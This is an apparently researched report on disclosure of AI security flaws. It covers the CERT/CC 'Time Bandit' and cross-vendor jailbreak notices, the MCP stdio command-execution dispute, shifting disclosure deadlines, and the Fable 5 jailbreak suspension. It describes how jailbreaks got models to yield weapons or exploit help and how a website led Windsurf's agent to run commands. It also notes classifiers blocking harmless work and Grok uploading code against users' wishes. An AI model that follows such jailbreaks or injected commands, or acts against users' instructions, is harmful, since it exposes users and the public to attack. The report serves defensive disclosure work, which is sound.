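| Model provider, such as OpenAI | The model's training, and filters on its inputs and outputs | What an application lets the model do |
| Maintainer of a protocol or framework, such as MCP | Shared code and its default settings | Getting applications to use the new version |
| Maker of a platform or product, such as LangFlow or Windsurf | Checks on users' input, approval steps, the agent's powers | Flaws in the model or the shared code, though it can build around some of them |
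| Deployer | Its own server: updates, isolation, internet access, stored keys | Most changes to the code or the model |

Outsiders can find it hard to tell which part of an AI product has failed. Longpre and colleagues note that people reach Anthropic's Claude through its website, its API and other companies' products, such as Cursor. Developers told them that fixing a flaw requires knowing the model, its version, how the user reached it and the user's location. Most of the 12 reporting systems in the survey asked only for the model's name or left the other details to an open text box. Eight of the 12 coordinate with other organisations after receiving a report, but few AI researchers had heard of coordinators such as CERT/CC.

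### Why the parties want different dates

Suppose a model provider can add a filter in a week, a framework's maintainers can release a repair in 30 days, and a platform needs 120 days in total to build that repair into its product. The platform will want the embargo to last 120 days. Deployers who could have switched off the affected feature would then not know to do so for four months. If the researcher publishes on day 30 instead, the platform's users would be exposed to a public flaw for 90 days.

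The first fix can also end the embargo by accident. When an open-source project changes its code, anyone can read the change and look for the same mistake in related projects. Changes to a hosted service reveal less, because an attacker who notices that a jailbreak no longer works on one chatbot learns little about how to attack another. A silent fix is therefore reasonable while other vendors are still working on their own fixes, as long as the vendor tells its customers afterwards.

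Many deployers can't take part in an embargo, and most can only learn of a flaw when everyone else does. OX used Shodan, a search engine for connected devices, to find 915 LangFlow servers on the public internet, but such a search doesn't necessarily identify the people responsible for them. Even if OX could have written to every operator, hundreds of organisations would probably not have kept the flaw secret for long.

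### The chance of a leak

If each of *n* parties has an independent chance *p* of leaking, the chance that at least one leaks is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 20 parties and a 5% chance each, that is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

| Parties who know | Chance of a leak at 1% each | Chance of a leak at 5% each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 10% |
| 5 | 5% | 23% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% |
| 20 | 18% | 64% |
| 50 | 39% | 92% |

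The 5% figure is only an illustration. The result depends heavily on it, and it also depends on the length of the embargo. If each party has a 5% risk of leaking over 90 days, and every day is equally risky, a 45-day embargo among 20 parties has a 40% chance of leaking. Halving the embargo's length reduces the risk as much as halving the number of parties.

Leaks are unlikely to be fully independent. Twenty companies might discuss a flaw on one mailing list, where a single stolen password could expose all of them at once. In the extreme case, where either every company leaks or none does, the overall chance of a leak is the same as for one company, only 5%. However, the formula counts only leaks, and a public fix can reveal the flaw even if every company keeps it secret.

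A finder does best to tell only those who can use the time before publication. A framework's maintainers need early notice because other people's repairs depend on theirs. Notifying a deployer who can do nothing until the patch arrives adds to the risk of a leak and helps the deployer little. But a finder who tells too few vendors leaves others unprepared on publication day, and some bug bounty terms forbid the finder to tell other vendors at all.

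### CERT/CC and the "Time Bandit" jailbreak

CERT/CC has handled jailbreaks much like software bugs. In November 2024 David Kuszmar found a jailbreak in OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o, later known as "Time Bandit", that could draw out instructions for making weapons, drugs or malware. SC Media, citing BleepingComputer, reports that Kuszmar went to CERT/CC after failing to reach OpenAI directly. According to heise online, which also cites BleepingComputer, OpenAI had referred him to its bug bounty platform, Bugcrowd.

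The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) notified OpenAI of a flaw in ChatGPT-4o on 16 December 2024 and published it on 30 January 2025, after the 45 days its standing policy provides. *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025) describes a failure that CERT/CC staff reproduced several times in a row. ChatGPT removed their question and displayed a message that it broke the rules, then answered it anyway, so one safeguard had flagged the request without stopping the model from responding.

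CERT/CC wrote that OpenAI had mitigated the flaw. It quoted a spokesperson who thanked it for the disclosure and said the company was always working to make its models more robust. The spokesperson did not describe any change or say how often the jailbreak still worked. The vendor table in the same notice lists OpenAI's status as "Unknown" and includes no statement from the company, so readers have only CERT/CC's word that OpenAI changed something.

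### Two jailbreaks in eight services

Three months later, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) published a harder case, *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025). It covers one jailbreak that worked on eight services and another that worked on seven of them, with almost the same wording each time. Kuszmar had reported the first and Jacob Liddle the second. CERT/CC considered each jailbreak low severity on its own, but thought the risk was higher because they worked on so many systems.

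All the vendors got the same publication date, 25 April 2025, but not the same notice:

| Vendor | CERT/CC's notice | Days until publication | Status listed for the first jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI | 6 March | 50 | Unknown |
| DeepSeek | 6 March | 50 | Not affected |
| Meta | 18 March | 38 | Unknown |
| X, listed as the vendor of Grok | 8 April | 17 | Unknown |

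CERT/CC named Microsoft's Copilot among the affected services, but its vendor list has no entry for Microsoft. It also did not explain why X was notified a month after the others. Giving X a full 45 days would have moved publication to 23 May and given the five vendors notified first 78 days. CERT/CC kept to the earlier date, which left X 17 days. X could change Grok on its own servers, but 17 days is still a short time to reproduce the problem, retrain a model or adjust a filter, and test the result.

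DeepSeek's statement, dated 27 March, is the only one in the list. The company had concluded that the model invented the "internal parameters" and "system prompt" in the reported example and that no real information had leaked. It classed the report as a "traditional jailbreak attack", not an architectural vulnerability, and promised to keep improving its protections. DeepSeek disputed the type of flaw but did not deny that the jailbreak worked, which explains how CERT/CC could name it among the affected services and also list it as "Not Affected".

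CERT/CC also wrote that various vendors had made statements and altered their services to stop the jailbreaks. It did not name the vendors, so a company choosing between Claude, Gemini and Grok could not tell from this which of them had changed. No upstream supplier could have repaired all eight services at once, because each vendor had to train or filter its own model even though the models shared a weakness.

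### The Model Context Protocol dispute

In the MCP case, the maintainers of the shared code could have changed it, but they did not agree that it was flawed. On 15 April 2026 the security company OX published findings about stdio, the method MCP uses to connect an AI application to a tool on the same computer. The application gives MCP's software development kit (SDK) a command, and the SDK runs it to start the tool. OX found that the SDK runs any command, even one that doesn't start an MCP tool. In that case the developer sees an error message, but only after the command has run.

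This is harmless if the developer wrote the command. If the application lets a stranger supply it, the stranger can run programs on the machine and read any data and keys stored there. In LangFlow, a visitor could do this without logging in. In Windsurf, a malicious website could make the editor's agent add a command to its own MCP settings, and Windsurf ran it without asking the user.

The dates come from OX, from VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* and from flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post whose author promotes his own tool for the same problem:

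- **7 January 2026:** OX contacts Anthropic.
- **11 January:** OX reports the problem to LangFlow.
- **About 16 January:** Anthropic adds advice to its security guidance to use stdio adapters with caution.
- **18 March:** LangFlow's maintainers acknowledge the report, after 66 days and repeated reminders.
- **15 April:** OX publishes, 98 days after contacting Anthropic.

By OX's account, it told Anthropic beforehand that it would publish, and Anthropic did not object.

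**OX's case for changing the protocol.** OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* argues that one change in the SDKs would protect every project built on them. It suggests several options, including a list of permitted commands and a setting that developers would have to switch on before the SDK accepted arbitrary commands. Leaving the checks to each developer had already failed in many products. Flowise, a platform for building AI applications, had restricted which commands it accepted, but OX got around the restriction in one step.

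Anthropic defended leaving the behaviour unchanged, calling it "expected". In a longer reply that flyingpenguin quotes from OX's report, it said "we believe that this design does represent a secure default". According to VentureBeat, whose questions Anthropic did not answer, the reasoning is that stdio exists to start programs, and anyone who can edit the settings is supposed to have permission to run commands on that machine. On this reasoning, restricting the commands would either break this function or push the attack into the program that the SDK starts. The Model Context Protocol project likewise warns in its security policy that stdio "is not a sandbox" and makes deployers responsible for isolating programs that run with reduced privileges.

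The maintainers of LangChain and FastMCP, two frameworks that pass commands through to the SDK, gave similar answers. LangChain said application developers are responsible for checking untrusted input. Cursor pointed out that its users have to accept any change to their MCP settings.

The Flowise result supports both sides. It shows that even a developer who knew of the danger could get the checks wrong. But Flowise's defence was a list of permitted commands, one of the changes OX wanted in the protocol, and OX bypassed it by passing a harmful instruction to a permitted program, which is roughly what Anthropic's side would predict. OX's proposed opt-in setting looks more useful, because a developer would at least have to notice the risk before accepting commands from users. It would not have helped Windsurf's users much, since an editor that lets people add their own tools would presumably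 have the setting switched on, and they needed Windsurf to ask before running a new command.

Outside opinion is split too. SecurityWeek's *‘By Design’ Flaw in MCP Could Enable Widespread AI Supply Chain Attacks* notes that GitHub's installation withstood OX's tests, which shows that a careful implementer can use MCP safely. The US National Security Agency's guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), also relies on implementers to enforce safe defaults. Carter Rees, an AI executive, told VentureBeat it was unrealistic to expect thousands of implementers to interpret the same boundary correctly, though he gave Anthropic credit for updating its guidance.

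### How many servers were exposed

OX's headline figure is "up to 200,000" vulnerable servers. According to flyingpenguin, OX counted 7,374 on Shodan. VentureBeat describes the rest as an extrapolation from the visible servers, which assumes about 27 installations in total for every visible one, but VentureBeat doesn't explain the source of that ratio. The smaller number is also uncertain, because VentureBeat describes those machines as having stdio active, and an attacker also needs a way to supply the command. OX's strongest evidence is that it ran commands on six live platforms with real users.

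The 150 million downloads are an even weaker measure of exposure. flyingpenguin lists 73 million for the Python SDK, 57 million for LiteLLM and 22 million for FastMCP, a total of 152 million. If OX reached its total this way, it may have counted some installations twice, because installing a project that depends on the SDK can also download the SDK. One developer can also download the same package many times.

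### Repairs project by project

OX made more than 30 separate disclosures. If each of 30 informed parties had a 5% risk of leaking, the chance of at least one leak would be 79%. Of the ten products in OX's published table, three had a patch (LiteLLM, Bisheng and DocsGPT), six were marked only as reported and one carried a warning. SecurityWeek wrote that the work had led to more than ten patched vulnerabilities, which doesn't match that table. On 1 May VentureBeat still could not confirm a fix for Windsurf or Langchain-Chatchat. It also pointed out that a company that patched LiteLLM would find the same default in the next MCP tool it set up.

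Under MCP's procedure for shared flaws, when someone reports a flaw in one official SDK, its maintainers check whether the others have it too, so that all of them can release repairs and advisories together. Anthropic decided that stdio was working as intended, so there were no SDK repairs or advisories to coordinate, and the maintainers of each downstream project had to decide for themselves whether it had a flaw and when to repair it.

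That decision gave OX little reason to keep waiting for Anthropic, but the other projects still needed time. LangFlow's maintainers received the report 94 days before OX published but acknowledged the problem only 28 days before. When the owner of shared code declines to change it, the researcher can fairly set a separate deadline for each project, counted from the day it receives its report, and need not extend that deadline because the project ignored the report for two months.

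## Calls for shorter deadlines, 2025 to 2026

A 90-day embargo protects users only if attackers don't find the flaw in the meantime. Project Zero allowed another 30 days for installing a patch, but this extra time helps only if attackers are slow to work out what the patch fixed. In 2026 several researchers argued that AI models had made both assumptions unsafe. That November, Project Zero and Anthropic announced shorter deadlines for the flaws they report to other companies.

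### How often several people find the same flaw

In spring 2026 Himanshu Anand, a security researcher, told an online shop about a flaw that let buyers get expensive goods for free. The shop replied that ten other people had reported it over about six weeks. Tom's Hardware's *Standard 90-day vulnerability disclosure policy is likely dead thanks to AI* describes his May essay, in which he argued that the 90-day window now protects nobody. He and a colleague had noticed that people hunting for bugs with AI tools were finding the same ones at almost the same time, and he assumed that criminals could find them too.

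Eleven reports show that this flaw was easy to find, but they don't show that AI made it easy. The shop accepted payment confirmations without checking that they were genuine, and a tester without AI might also have noticed this mistake.

Google's *Expanding Transparency* says the company now sees 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023. It doesn't say how many reports Google receives in total or how soon duplicates follow the first report, so the figure can't show how likely an attacker is to find a particular flaw within 90 days. Anthropic also says it sees "a higher rate of vulnerability rediscovery", but the statement quoted in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* gives no number.

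Open-source developers disagreed about embargoes. Bachmeyer (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, pointed to a flaw that several groups using language models had reported while the first report was under embargo. He wanted maintainers to refuse embargoes for flaws found with language models and repair them in public at once, because nobody can know who else has run the same tool and kept quiet. Stanley (2026) had objected to similar reasoning a month earlier. Public models were slow and expensive, he wrote, so saying that anyone could repeat a search was like saying that anyone with enough time and money could find any flaw. But he doubted the models would stay slow, and he also advised colleagues to avoid embargoes unless they were necessary.

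### How quickly a fix becomes an attack

On 22 August 2026 Anil Madhavapeddy released a security fix for cohttp, software for building web servers in the OCaml programming language. The flaw could let visitors reach files outside a site's shared folder. In *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, Madhavapeddy (2026) recalls posting the proposed fix publicly for review, which normally takes a few days. About ten minutes later his own website was receiving probes for that kind of flaw. His AI agent had needed less than a minute to write a working attack, and he found that a rough idea of the problem was enough for an agent to start from.

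The agent's attack is good evidence that exploiting a simple flaw can now take very little time. The probes are weaker evidence, because automated scanners constantly try this old type of attack on websites. Connecting the probes with the fix would require knowing how many the site receives on an ordinary day.

Madhavapeddy also cites Google's *M-Trends* report, which puts the average time to exploitation at minus seven days, meaning that attacks began on average a week before the patch. The average was about 63 days in 2018 and 2019 and fell below zero in 2024. It covers only flaws that attackers exploited, and an attack that comes before a patch can't result from studying it. The figure is therefore a reason to produce patches sooner, but it is weak evidence of how fast attackers turn patches into exploits. Much of the fall also came before the models of 2026.

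In an older experiment on the value of a hint, Fang and colleagues tested an agent built on GPT-4 on 15 known flaws. It exploited 13 of them (87%) when it had the public CVE description and one (7%) when it didn't. Madhavapeddy takes this as evidence that a hint is enough, but it also means that secrecy worked well against that agent. Newer models find many flaws without a description, so secrecy probably protects less now.

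Attackers first tried to exploit a flaw in marimo, a tool for writing Python programs, 9 hours after the advisory, although nobody had published a working attack. For a flaw in LangFlow, it took 20 hours. Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview model turned recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and Windows into working attacks within hours, at about $2,000 each. Withholding the details still has some value, because an attacker who can copy a published attack saves that money.

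### Project Zero's early notices and "Full X"

In July 2025, Project Zero began announcing each report within about a week of sending it to the vendor. Willis denied that the notices would help attackers, calling them "an alert, not a blueprint". He accepted that they would bring unwelcome attention to vendors whose flaws nobody else could fix, but said such vendors were now a minority of those Project Zero reported to.

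Madhavapeddy's experience makes that assurance less convincing, though a notice that names only "Apple" and "Image Codecs" reveals much less than a public fix. Google Project Zero also hoped to track how long fixes take to reach people's devices. On the list of 3 November 2026, it could give a date for the first protected device in only 11 of the year's 57 closed reports.

Ten days later Project Zero abandoned the 90+30 rule. Silvanovich (2026) wrote in *Policy and Disclosure* that attackers could now work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so the extra 30 days created "a false sense of secrecy". The team was also finding several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and could no longer negotiate with vendors over whether each one was fixed.

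The new policy is called "Full X", where X is the number of days between report and publication. Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026) gives the schedule:

- **From November 2026:** 90 days.
- **From 2 February 2027:** 60 days.
- **From 3 January 2028:** 30 days.

Releasing a patch no longer changes when Project Zero publishes a flaw's details, and the 14-day grace period is gone. Project Zero has a separate policy for flaws already under attack. It may also publish early if the details are already public or the vendor asks, and may still give hardware flaws more time. Severity doesn't affect the date, because Project Zero argues that a flaw's severity doesn't change how likely attackers are to find it.

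Vendors told Project Zero that suddenly shortening the deadline would expose unfixed flaws and could make them fix the flaws it reports before more serious ones. Some vendors might stop trying to meet the deadline, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028*. Project Zero's gradual schedule partly addresses the first objection.

How a shorter deadline affects users depends on whether vendors repair flaws faster. Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of finding a flaw within 90 days, with the same risk every day. If a 30-day deadline makes the vendor repair the flaw on day 30 instead of day 90, the chance that an attacker finds it before the repair falls from 50% to about 21%. If the vendor needs 75 days whatever the deadline, that chance is about 44% under a 90-day deadline but 100% under a 30-day deadline, because the flaw is published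 45 days before the repair.

With shorter deadlines, many vendors would have to close reports much faster. Of the 57 reports closed in 2026, 38 took more than 30 days and 21 took more than 60. The makers of FreeType, a library for displaying fonts, closed four within four days, while Samsung's mobile division took 36 to 77 days. All of them had a 90-day deadline, so some could probably have finished sooner.

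A month can pass before anyone starts repairing a flaw. Wiz used AI models to find a flaw in PHP, the programming language behind WordPress, and reported it on 24 August 2026. In the intended timeline that Willison quotes, PHP's security team acknowledged the report 28 days later, and patches were due on 21 October. A 30-day deadline would have expired on 23 September, two days after the acknowledgement.

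### What Anthropic and OpenAI do with flaws they find

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* (2026) set a 90-day deadline in March. On 16 November Anthropic announced shorter limits for flaws it reports from 1 January 2027, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* lists:

| Time limit | March 2026 rules | Reports from January 2027 |
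|---|---|---|
| Deadline for high and critical flaws | 90 days | 30 days |
| Deadline for other flaws | 90 days | 45 days |
| Silence before Anthropic turns to a coordinator | 30 days | 15 days |
| Wait between a patch and full technical details | 45 days | 30 days |
| Deadline when attackers are already using the flaw | 7 days | 7 days |

The March rules allow a 14-day extension for a maintainer who is making progress, and a further 7 days when attackers are already using the flaw. If a flaw affects many projects, Anthropic aims to tell all of them before publishing. It also tries to agree on a pace with any project about to receive many reports. The 2027 rules provide for an agreed timeline for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure.

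Anthropic will wait 30 days after a patch before publishing full details, a delay that Project Zero considers pointless. The two also disagree about how a flaw's severity should affect the deadline. Anthropic allows less time to fix serious flaws because attackers who find them can do more harm, but for the same reason, publishing those flaws before they are fixed also does more harm.

Maintainers were already struggling with the number of reports. In June 2026 Anthropic's public dashboard listed 1,596 reported flaws in 281 projects, and only 97 of the flaws had a patch. Some of those reports were probably recent, but even in November Anthropic was giving maintainers 30 more days for serious flaws that had passed the 90-day deadline. Marcus Hutchins, another security researcher, warned in ITPro's article that maintainers would eventually "burn out and give up".

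OpenAI had expected the same flood of reports but reached the opposite conclusion about deadlines. *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) left OpenAI's timelines "open-ended by default" because the company expected AI to find more complex bugs that might take longer to repair properly. The September text of its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) says, "We do not commit to strict publication timelines." OpenAI usually waits for the vendor's consent, but it may publish without consent if attackers are using the flaw, the vendor doesn't respond or hasn't acted diligently, the law requires publication, or publication is essential to protect people.

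OpenAI's policy suits a maintainer with a long queue. But it relies on the flaw staying secret during the wait, an assumption Anthropic and Project Zero had given up by late 2026. It also sets no deadline for a slow vendor, though OpenAI can still publish if the vendor takes too long.

### What they offer people who report flaws to them

Google's reward programme sets no deadline for Google's own repairs. Google promises to fix flaws in "a sensible timeframe" and asks for "a reasonable advance notice when reporters intend to publicly disclose". A researcher who gave that notice and published on day 90 would apparently comply, so Google's terms are compatible with the kind of deadline Project Zero sets.

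Google will also publish the reports themselves if they are submitted on or after 1 December 2026 and earn at least $10,000, but no sooner than 30 days after the repair. Project Zero had just rejected a 30-day wait after a patch as meaningless. Google may need some of that time to remove private information, but the wait is hard to justify as protection for users of a hosted service, because they have no patch to install.

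OpenAI asks for more secrecy than Google does. Under its policy on CVE identifiers, OpenAI will coordinate a disclosure timeline "once a solution or sufficient mitigation is in place". A researcher would therefore have no agreed date while a deadline could still put pressure on the company. The policy also doesn't specify who decides what is sufficient, which matters for a flaw like prompt injection that OpenAI doesn't expect to solve completely. When OpenAI finds a flaw in another vendor's product, it reserves the right to judge whether that vendor has been diligent enough. It generally doesn't take part in other companies' bug bounties, though it invites researchers to use its own.

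Anthropic's 30-day deadline applies to flaws it finds in other people's software. Flaws that outsiders report to Anthropic generally come under a separate policy. A researcher who finds a serious flaw in Claude can still cite the 30 days as Anthropic's view of how long such a flaw is likely to stay secret, but not as a promise to fix it in that time.

### Whether shorter deadlines suit AI products

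Attackers can't reverse-engineer a patch that exists only on the vendor's servers, so the risk of their doing so is a weak reason for shorter deadlines for hosted services. A short deadline suits an ordinary bug in a hosted service mainly because the vendor can sometimes fix it for everyone within a day. Thirty days would leave time to test the fix and check other apps for the same mistake.

The same is true of many routes for stealing data, such as the leak in Claude's web-reading tool that became public in July 2026. When Ayush Paul reported it, Anthropic told him it had already found the problem internally, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), so two parties had found the flaw independently before Anthropic fixed it. In the same month, xAI added privacy controls after publicity about its Grok coding agent, which uploaded users' entire codebases even when they told it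 not to.

For AI software that customers install, the speed of attacks matters more. The LangFlow case suggests deployers may have less than a day between an advisory and the first attempted attack. They need to know as soon as the flaw is public which feature to switch off, in case they can't install the patch that day.

A 30-day deadline may also encourage vendors to close one hole and leave the design alone, as Project Zero found with quick patches in 2019. Elad Meged, who repeatedly bypassed Anthropic's fixes to Claude Code Action, also found that Google's Gemini CLI failed to enforce a restriction set by its operator. He told Help Net Security that Google called its advisory an "Update to the Trust Model", which he thought described the underlying problem. Changing an agent's trust model may well take more than a month. A researcher could set 30 days for closing the known hole and allow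 longer for the redesign.

Shorter deadlines help much less with weaknesses in the model itself. A vendor can receive a hundred reports of the same prompt injection and still not know how to make a model reliably ignore hidden instructions. If the vendor has no way to improve the model, neither 30 days nor 90 will help. If the vendor is already training a more resistant model, it may need 60 days, and publishing the attack text on day 30 would expose users just before the improvement arrived.

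Project Zero's argument about severity does not hold for a jailbreak that produces weapons instructions, because severity affects how much harm publication can do, even though it may not affect how likely attackers are to find the flaw. Even if ten honest researchers have found the same jailbreak, publishing its text would give it to many people who could not have found it themselves. A 30-day deadline could reasonably apply to announcing that the jailbreak exists and how the vendor responded, but not to publishing its text.

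## The Fable 5 jailbreak report and the suspension of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US government restricted Anthropic's newest models in response to a report of one jailbreak, three days after their release. Anthropic said officials gave it 90 minutes to withdraw them. By comparison, Project Zero gives vendors seven days to fix a flaw even when attackers are already using it.

### The release and the first jailbreak claims

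Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive work and released Fable 5 to the public with stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, as a safety margin.

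Anthropic had warned at launch that it probably couldn't make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. It had also told the government about the planned release several times and heard no objection, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

Soon after the release, an anonymous hacker called Pliny the Liberator claimed on X to have got around Fable 5's restrictions and posted screenshots that appeared to show answers about cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that Fable 5 had not produced some of the answers and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. The company said Pliny had talked the model out of refusing, which does not switch off the separate classifiers.

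Pliny's claim was unrelated to Amazon's report, but it may have influenced officials. CyberScoop writes that claims from Amazon and another researcher reportedly alarmed the administration.

### How Amazon's report reached the government

Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and offers Anthropic's models to cloud customers, tested whether Fable 5 would help find software vulnerabilities. Katie Moussouris, who founded the security company Luta Security and helped write the international standards for vulnerability disclosure, describes their paper in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but would repair it, and the repairs revealed where the flaws were.

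The main events, with times in US Eastern Time, were:

- **By 11 June:** Amazon tells Anthropic about the jailbreak. Neither company has given the date.
- **11 June:** Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentions it to White House officials and then to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.
- **12 June, 1 p.m.:** The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company.
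- **12 June, 5:21 p.m.:** Anthropic receives an export-control order from the Commerce Department.
- **12 June, 9:59 p.m.:** Fable 5 stops answering a script that Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, was running to detect the cut-off.
- **26 June:** The government lets a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again.
- **30 June:** Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdraws the controls on both models.
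- **1 July:** Fable 5 returns worldwide.

Accounts differ on why Jassy raised the matter. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, cite two sources familiar with Amazon who say that he was on a call about something else and that officials sent him to Bessent. They add that he told Bessent he was worried about every company's most advanced models. But Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, reports that a source told Politico the government had asked Amazon for feedback on Fable 5. Amazon won't discuss it. Axios reported that at least five other companies also called officials, but did not report what the companies told them.

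The order required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* found the legal basis uncertain, since a user who sends a prompt never receives the model itself. The letter cited a rule about foreign military intelligence services but did not explain what those services could do with the models.

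### What each side said

Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on the evening of the order, said that officials had given the company only verbal evidence and that other public models could find the same flaws. Anthropic had reviewed "a report that we believe is the basis of the government's directive". An earlier version of the statement, which Willison preserved, just said "the report". Anthropic apparently had to infer which document had prompted the order.

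Anthropic later tested its claim. Three less capable models found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models Anthropic tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could do the same.

These results are good evidence that the answers in Amazon's report gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere, but weaker evidence about the jailbreak itself. Amazon's researchers used flaws that were already known or that they had planted, so the report couldn't show whether the same request would get Fable 5 to find flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find. Anthropic says the jailbreak exposed no such ability, but it hasn't described a test on harder code.

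The administration blamed Anthropic's response. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote on X that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Tom's Hardware quotes Sacks as saying the government then acted "reluctantly". A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had dismissed the problem as isolated when it should have fixed it or paused access.

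Anthropic kept Fable 5 online after the 90 minutes ran out, so Sacks is right that it didn't withdraw the model when asked. It is less clear that Amodei refused a fix. He argued on the calls that the jailbreak was narrow, which could mean he saw nothing to fix or wanted more time. Ninety minutes was probably too short to train and test a new classifier. The two sides also disagree about how much warning there was. An official described hours of talks early on Friday, while Anthropic's source said the ultimatum came without an earlier sign of a national security concern. Neither side has published a record of the calls.

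Officials may have had evidence that they didn't share. Semafor reported that the government suspected a group linked to China of using the jailbreak, but the basis for the suspicion was unclear. Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access in their conversations.

Moussouris thought the behaviour was not a jailbreak. She argued that programmers need a model to repair code and test the repair, and that Anthropic couldn't remove that ability without making Fable 5 worse for defenders. She wrote that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed". Anthropic had given her the paper and asked for her opinion, so she was not a neutral reviewer. But she believed she was the only outside expert who had read it, and her technical description largely matches Anthropic's later account.

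Her post also made the technique public, and Fortune (2026) quoted its wording in an article on 15 June, six days after the release. Fable 5 was offline at the time, so nobody could use the technique on it. None of the published accounts mentions an embargo or an agreed publication date for Amazon's report.

### The new classifier

According to press accounts, officials asked during the talks for safeguards that nobody could bypass, which no AI company knows how to build. The government eventually accepted less. Anthropic trained a classifier that it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, and it says the few answers that still get through are too vague to help an attacker. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily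 strong.

The 99% figure covers one technique. Anthropic did not publish the number of tries or say whether the testers could adapt, so the figure doesn't show how well the classifier would stop a persistent attacker.

Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model. According to Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.8 could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration, so the classifier does little to keep the results in Amazon's report from an attacker. The classifier would matter more if the same technique worked on harder flaws, which Opus 4.8 might miss.

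The new classifier also made Fable 5 less useful. Anthropic acknowledged that it would flag more harmless requests during routine coding, and *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that users soon complained. Moussouris had predicted that any fix would weaken the model for defence, and in a later post criticised "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders".

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

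Anthropic blamed part of the confusion on the lack of a common way to rate jailbreaks. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

A jailbreak gets a score on four axes:

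| Axis | Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they have? | Existing tools do as much | It greatly speeds up experts' work |
| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack does it work on? | One vulnerability | Many different tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | How much work turns it into an attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
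| Discoverability | How easily can attackers obtain it? | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | It is already public |

The sum of the four scores gives a provisional level. Assessors can raise that level but not lower it, for example when the vendor has no prospect of a fix. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives examples from both ends of the scale. A public prompt that disables a model's safeguards across many kinds of attack is rated CJS-4, while a request that yields a textbook SQL injection is rated CJS-0.

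Anthropic uses Log4Shell, a vulnerability that became public in December 2021, to show how a jailbreak's rating depends on the date. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell that month, when no other tool could, would have produced a large capability gain. The same jailbreak today would rate CJS-0, because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

An embargo on a jailbreak that the vendor can't fully fix could end once other tools can do what the jailbreak unlocks, because publishing it would then add little danger. Moussouris expected many foreign and openly available models to match Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within months. A researcher could therefore agree to review the embargo every three months, for example, and test whether the jailbreak still lets attackers do anything they can't do with other tools.

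The discoverability axis is harder to use for setting dates. A secret jailbreak scores zero on it and a published one scores the maximum, so the same flaw can rate lower because its finder cooperated by keeping it secret. If Anthropic uses the rating to decide how quickly to act, as it proposes, that finder could wait longer for a repair. A vendor could avoid this by basing its repair schedule on the other three axes and using discoverability only to decide on emergency measures.

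The scale alone would not have settled the June dispute. Anthropic would have rated the capability gain in Amazon's report at zero (CJS-0), while the administration evidently thought the gain was much higher. But both sides would have known to test whether weaker models could produce the same results.

### Reporting a cyber jailbreak to Anthropic

Anthropic also opened a programme on HackerOne where researchers can submit cyber jailbreaks for Fable 5, and said it was creating a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. It promised to start adding preliminary defences against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it had confirmed their severity.

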